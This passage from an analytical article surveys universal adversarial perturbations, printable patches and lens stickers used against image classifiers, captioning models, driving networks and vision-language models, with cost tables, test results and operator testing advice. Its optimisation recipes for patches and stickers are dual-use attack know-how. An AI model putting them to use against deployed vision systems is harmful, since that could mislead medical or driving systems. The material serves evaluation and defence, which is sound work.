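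for the same images, norm and budget. If the true robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 tests is 67.8%, no universal pattern within its budget can change more than 32.2% of its labels. AutoAttack may have missed some successful perturbations, so the real limit could be somewhat higher. The actual fooling rate is probably lower than the limit, because one pattern has to work on many images at once.

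This guarantee holds only for the tested budget and norm. The universal patterns of 2016 used an ℓ∞ budget of 10 grey levels, slightly more than the usual 8, and their ℓ2 versions could change individual pixels by much more. PGD training also takes several times as much compute as universal training and lowers accuracy on clean images, which are significant drawbacks for someone worried only about universal patterns.

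### Networks that correct the input

A defender who cannot retrain a classifier can place a second network in front of it to correct images that may contain a universal pattern. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed while the second network learns to correct perturbed images so that the classifier gives them the same labels it gave the clean versions. A separate detector can identify which images need correcting, to avoid altering clean ones.

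Universal patterns suit this approach better than single-image perturbations because the same pattern recurs and the correcting network can learn to recognise it. The approach has a weakness similar to that of the pool of ten, because the correcting network learns from patterns computed for the classifier alone. An attacker who can read both networks' weights can treat them as one larger network and use its gradients to compute a new pattern. A fair test therefore has to attack the whole system, including the detector, rather than reuse the patterns from training.

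## What universal perturbations change for a deployed classifier

A single-image attack starts when an image arrives. The attacker then has to run at least two passes through a differentiable model before the classifier receives the image. The attacker computes a universal perturbation in advance and only has to add it to each new image. For a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph, that takes 150,528 additions, while one forward pass through a large network takes billions of operations.

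### The cost of attacking 10,000 images

The table shows how many passes each attack needs for a stream of 10,000 images. The universal attack uses plain gradient ascent, which takes 400,000 passes in advance. The last column gives the number of images after which each single-image attack has also used 400,000 passes.

| Attack | Passes per arriving image | Passes for 10,000 images | Break-even point, in images |
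|---|---|---|---|
| Universal pattern | 0 | 400,000, all in advance | – |
| FGSM | 2 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| DeepFool, ten rival classes, 3 steps | 33 | 330,000 | About 12,100 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40 | 400,000 | 10,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1,000 steps with c fixed | 2,000 | 20 million | 200 |
| Carlini–Wagner, full search over c | 400,000 | 4 billion | 1 |

The universal attack uses no fewer passes than FGSM until the stream reaches 200,000 images. A refined method such as DM-UAP, with about 42 passes per image and update, takes about 8.4 million passes in advance and matches PGD's total only at 210,000 images. Pass counts overstate FGSM's advantage, though, because it fails on many images, as it did in the ImageNet test by Kurakin and colleagues.

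When the computation happens also matters more than how much there is. An attacker can compute a universal pattern in advance on rented hardware, but has to run a single-image attack after the image appears and before the classifier reads it. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. In the 2015 timings on GoogLeNet, both FGSM and DeepFool took longer than that. Today's processors are much faster, but malicious software inside a camera may not have access to one. It could still store a universal pattern, which takes about 150 kilobytes at one byte per value. Chaubey and colleagues call universal perturbations more practical to deploy for this reason.

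### The conditions an attacker has to meet

How useful a universal pattern is depends on how the attacker can alter the input. Someone who uploads pictures to a content filter or attaches them to an insurance claim has each file and plenty of time, so a single-image attack usually suits them better because it needs a smaller change. Malicious software between a camera and a classifier has little time per frame, so a stored pattern is most useful there. An attacker who can alter only the scene or the lens doesn't know the images in advance and has to use a universal attack, but optics rule out a faint pattern that covers every pixel.

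The attacker also needs the classifier's weights or a close substitute. Patterns computed for one of the convolutional networks of 2016 fooled another on 39% to 74% of images. Developers often start from a public network, which makes a substitute easier to find. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, note that makers of medical classifiers often fine-tune networks pretrained on ImageNet. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed patterns against such networks from natural images alone, so keeping patient images confidential is not enough to prevent the attack.

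Finally, the pattern has to survive any processing before classification, such as resizing, cropping and compression. Suppose a pattern v on four pixels in a row changes a class score by 3v₁ − v₂ + 3v₃ − v₄, and the attacker wants to raise that score. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best pattern is (ε, −ε, ε, −ε), which raises the score by 8ε. If cropping shifts this alternating pattern by one pixel, it becomes (−ε, ε, −ε, ε) and lowers the score by 8ε. If the software halves the resolution by averaging neighbouring pixels, the pattern cancels to zero.

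The universal patterns of Park and colleagues kept some of their effect after a sideways shift, but resizing weakened DeepFool's perturbations in a test by Jetley and colleagues. An attack's success can also depend on the camera. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that fooled a classifier when images came through one camera's processing software but had no effect with other cameras' software.

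### Patches and lens stickers

Attackers can prepare for such changes by including them when they compute the perturbation. In the four-pixel example, the first pixel has weights of 3 and −1 in the two alignments, which average to 1, and the weights of the other pixels also average to 1. The best pattern for the average is therefore (ε, ε, ε, ε). It changes the score by only 4ε, but it does so in both alignments, and averaging neighbouring pixels leaves the pattern unchanged.

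The general technique is called expectation over transformation. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) traces it to a 3D-printed object that fooled classifiers under different lighting and camera angles. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a version of it to make a printable picture that gives a scene a chosen label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) writes the aim as an average, which for a target label amounts to

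maximise over p: the mean over x, t and l of log P(target | A(p, x, t, l))

The function A applies a transformation t to the patch p, then pastes it onto image x at location l. In each training round described in *DPatch* (2018), the computer gives the patch a random position, size and rotation, then updates it using the resulting gradient. The finished patch does not depend on exact alignment, so the attacker can print it and place it somewhere in view.

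A patch is universal in the same sense as the patterns of 2016, but it concentrates the change in a small area. An ℓ2 norm of 2,000 spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph changes each value by about 5 grey levels. The same norm confined to a square of 22 × 22 pixels, 1% of the picture, allows a change of about 52 levels per value. Patches usually have no limit on the size of the change, so anyone looking at the scene can see them. The attacker gives up secrecy for an effect that survives printing and changes in distance and angle.

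Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put the pattern on the lens instead. A small opaque dot on a lens is far out of focus and appears in the picture as a large translucent spot. They describe each pixel under a dot as

(1 − α)·x + α·γ

where x is the original pixel value, γ is the dot's colour and α is its opacity, which fades with distance from the centre. With α = 0.3 and γ = 200, a pixel value of 100 rises to 130, while a value of 220 falls to 214. The sticker is the same for every image, but the change it makes depends on the picture behind it.

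Most choices of colour, size and opacity are impossible to print. Li and colleagues therefore printed 50 single dots on transparent film, photographed scenes with and without them, and fitted the formula to the results. That fixed the radius and opacity and left ten colours to choose from. They then added dots one by one, testing every colour at each point of a 45 × 45 grid, or 20,250 options per dot, and adjusted the final positions by gradient descent. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot made the spot in the picture fainter rather than smaller, so a lens sticker cannot reproduce the fine detail of a faint full-image pattern.

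### Digital tests on medical images

In digital tests, researchers change the stored pixel values directly, so the results show what happens once an attacker has met the access condition. Hirano and colleagues tested seven network designs on three kinds of medical image. They used the 2016 algorithm with FGSM in place of DeepFool, and random noise of the same norm as a control. The table gives results in ℓ2, with the budget as a share of the average image's norm. The last column shows how often, on average, the pattern made for Inception V3 fooled the six other designs.

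| Images | Classes | Budget | Inception V3 | Random noise, Inception V3 | Range over seven designs | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 4% | 92.2% | 14.1% | 87.6–94.5% | About 45% |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 6% | 70.2% | 1.0% | 50.3–72.8% | About 2% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4% | 81.7% | 2.4% | 49.3–81.7% | About 10% |

For the skin images, the budget comes to a root-mean-square change of about 6.6 grey levels. Hirano and colleagues call the patterns almost imperceptible.

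On the X-rays, the perturbation changed the fewest labels for the two VGG networks, about 50%, because they gave nearly every perturbed image the same label. Half the test images showed pneumonia and half did not, so giving them all one label changes half the labels and makes the classifier useless. For Inception V3, the perturbation changed more than 50% of labels, so it must have switched many X-rays from healthy to pneumonia and many others from pneumonia to healthy, which no fixed perturbation can do to a linear classifier.

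Targeted patterns needed only half the norm on the skin images. With the norm limited to 2%, a pattern targeting melanoma made Inception V3 label 94.4% of the images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% under random noise. A pattern targeting harmless moles made it label 93.3% as moles, which is less impressive because about two thirds of the test images were moles already.

The results in the transfer column considerably weaken the case that these attacks are a practical threat. Every design was vulnerable to its own pattern, but on retinal scans Inception V3's pattern was hardly better than noise at fooling other designs. The targeted patterns did not transfer on any of the three tasks. Hirano and colleagues suggest that transfer may need colour images and many classes, as in ImageNet. Retraining on ten patterns, the defence Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried in 2016, cut the fooling rate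 from 70.2% to 13.1% on retinal scans but only from 92.2% to 82.1% on skin lesions.

### Digital tests on captions and driving videos

Recent work has moved from classifiers to models that connect images with language. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a captioning model, using its weights and 20 photographs. The attack changes the same 7 of BLIP's 577 image patches in every picture, about 1.2% of the area, with no limit on the size of the change. It reportedly produces a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time, but the test set held only 50 images, so each one shifts the rate by two percentage points. Success also varied with the target word. With three patches, it was 80% for "bottle" and 24% for "dough". A version that scattered the change over the picture had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels to do as well as the patch attack.

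Other papers from 2026 extend universal attacks to further uses of these models. *LAMP* attacks models that take several images at once, and *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* attacks models that process images and text together. This work is more worrying for operators than the results on any one model because many products build on the same few public image encoders, especially CLIP, so an attacker can more easily find a close substitute for the deployed model.

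*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacked networks that turn a camera image directly into steering and acceleration commands. The attack used 14 urban driving videos, some real and some simulated, and computed one faint pattern for each video and network. Steering errors averaged 29.2° and 25.6° on two networks but only 3.54° on a third, a transformer. Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h.

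These figures overstate the danger on a road. *UniAda* computes each pattern from the frames of the video it then attacks, but a real attacker would have to fool the network on frames not yet recorded. The attack also needs the network's weights and write access to the camera feed. Because the videos are fixed recordings, a wrong command doesn't change later frames, so the experiment cannot test whether the car would leave its lane or correct itself.

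### A simulated roadside patch

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, placed patches on bus shelters and billboards in CARLA, a driving simulator. They tested three vision-language models that describe the scene and recommend an action. In one scenario, the patch is meant to make the model recommend driving on as the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h. In the other, the patch is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into a barrier, while the car travels at 85 km/h on a motorway.

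The attack used no gradients. In each of 150 rounds, a search method tried adding and subtracting 20 random changes to the patch, for a total of about 6,000 queries per patch. Each candidate also had five slightly altered copies, so the total could be nearer 30,000 if every copy took its own query. The table gives the share of frames at the crossing in which each model recommended the unsafe action.

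| Patch computed for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three (universal) | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that using different models in different vehicles offers little protection, and the high transfer rates support this conclusion. But the universal patch gave no advantage, since the patch computed for LeapVAD alone did slightly better on the two other models and clearly better on LeapVAD itself.

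Small differences in the table mean little because each result comes from five drives of 8 to 12 frames, and neighbouring frames look alike. The rates also include any unsafe advice a model would have given without a patch. Most importantly, nobody printed these patches. The random changes during training covered shifts of up to 5 pixels and brightness changes of up to 10%, a much narrower range than weather, dirt and darkness produce on a road.

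### Physical tests

Li and colleagues printed stickers with six dots, fixed them to a camera and filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug from different angles and distances, in five videos of 1,000 frames. ResNet-50 gave the attacker's chosen label to 52.5% of the frames and the correct label to 26.7%. The rate for the chosen label ranged from 42.7% for a mug labelled as a candle to 60.5% for a street sign labelled as a guitar pick.

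The drop in accuracy caused by the stickers is hard to measure, because unusual camera angles alone can cause many errors and the results include no videos of the same objects without a sticker. Frames classified with the attackers' chosen label are stronger evidence, because an awkward angle would rarely cause a street sign to be classified as a guitar pick. However, the five thousand frames show only a few objects. The sticker designed to get keyboards classified as computer mice worked on 54.8% of video frames but on only 36% of ImageNet's keyboard photographs in a digital test, perhaps because those photographs show many different keyboards. Each sticker also targets a single class of object, so it is universal in a narrower sense than the 2016 patterns, and Li and colleagues needed the classifier's weights to design it.

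In their best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker on a table, and VGG-16 classified the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence. Later surveys list many variations. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), for example, includes raindrop-like patterns on a lens.

An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a complete vision system. Li and colleagues recount a 2017 dispute in which one group argued that physical attacks fail under realistic changes of view. Two other groups then built attacks that worked, one of which used stickers to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The first group replied that the same stickers did not fool standard object detectors, which have to locate the sign in the scene before classifying it.

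### The dispute over practical relevance

Sceptics accept these results but doubt that attackers would use them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, write that abundant real-world evidence suggests that attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. That observation concerns network traffic, whose features are harder to alter freely than pixels, so it applies to images only by analogy.

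*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it is unclear who else would have a reason to.

There are few cases, most likely because attackers have easier methods. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers have options besides adversarial examples. Someone close enough to put a sticker on a lens can paint over the lens, and software that can add a pattern to every frame can usually replace the frame. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that real attackers face a whole system rather than a single model, rarely have the model's weights, and don't need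 to keep their changes invisible.

The need for gradients protects a classifier least against universal patterns, because anyone can copy a pattern once one skilled person has computed it. Simpler attacks do not always have the same effect. Painting over a camera lens causes an obvious fault, while a sticker can leave the picture usable and produce a plausible wrong label. An attacker who does not care about being seen can use a patch, which is easier to deliver than a faint pattern.

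An attacker's motive is harder to establish. Hirano and colleagues mention insurance fraud and interference with the approval of drugs and devices. But a fraudster who submits the images can attack each one separately, so fraud is a better reason to worry about adversarial examples in general than about universal perturbations.

A few dominant labels in a classifier's output may reveal a universal attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that universal perturbations are hard to detect because they barely alter the distribution of the images, but this argument doesn't cover the distribution of the labels. In the skin-lesion test, most attacked images received one of two diagnoses that together made up 4.5% of the test set, so an operator who looked at the totals would notice the shift.

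An attacker can avoid detection by altering only a small share of the images. Suppose those two diagnoses normally make up 4.5% of the labels, and the pattern produces them on 80% of the images it touches. If the attacker alters 5% of the images, the diagnoses' share of the labels rises by 3.8 percentage points, nearly six standard deviations in a batch of 1,000. If the attacker alters 1%, it rises by less than 0.8 points, barely more than one standard deviation, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. The Inception V3 result on X-rays also suggests that a pattern that swaps two equally common labels could make most diagnoses wrong while leaving the totals almost unchanged.

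### What an operator can test

An operator can measure the fooling rate without settling the dispute about motives. The operator should add the pattern where an attacker could, usually before resizing, cropping and compression, and then run the images through the normal software. The test needs at least two patterns, one computed on the bare network and one computed with random versions of the preprocessing included. If only the first fails, the preprocessing has merely broken the pattern's alignment, and a better-prepared attacker would still fool the classifier. The test should also include random noise of the same norm as a control, because such noise alone changed 14.1% of Inception V3's labels on skin lesions. With 1,000 images, a measured fooling rate of 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

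For systems that use a camera, placing a printed patch or sticker in front of the actual device is a better test than using a digital pattern. The test footage should include the same objects without the attack, and enough different objects to show whether the result is specific to one of them.

An operator can test transfer by applying patterns computed on public models, starting with the network or encoder its own model was built from. Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the vulnerability in their three driving models to the image encoder, so changing the final layer or the language model may offer little protection. The highest success rate among the public models matters more than the average, because an attacker can try patterns from several. A low rate is reassuring only while the operator's weights and choice of starting network stay secret.

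These tests also show which labels the patterns tend to produce. The operator can record the usual share of each of those labels and set an alarm for a sudden rise. The shares should be tracked separately for each camera or uploader, because an attack on one source may be too small to notice in the total. A new clinic or a change of season can also set off the alarm, so someone has to look at the images before concluding that there was an attack. The operator also needs to check a random sample of images by hand to catch swapped labels, which leave the totals unchanged.
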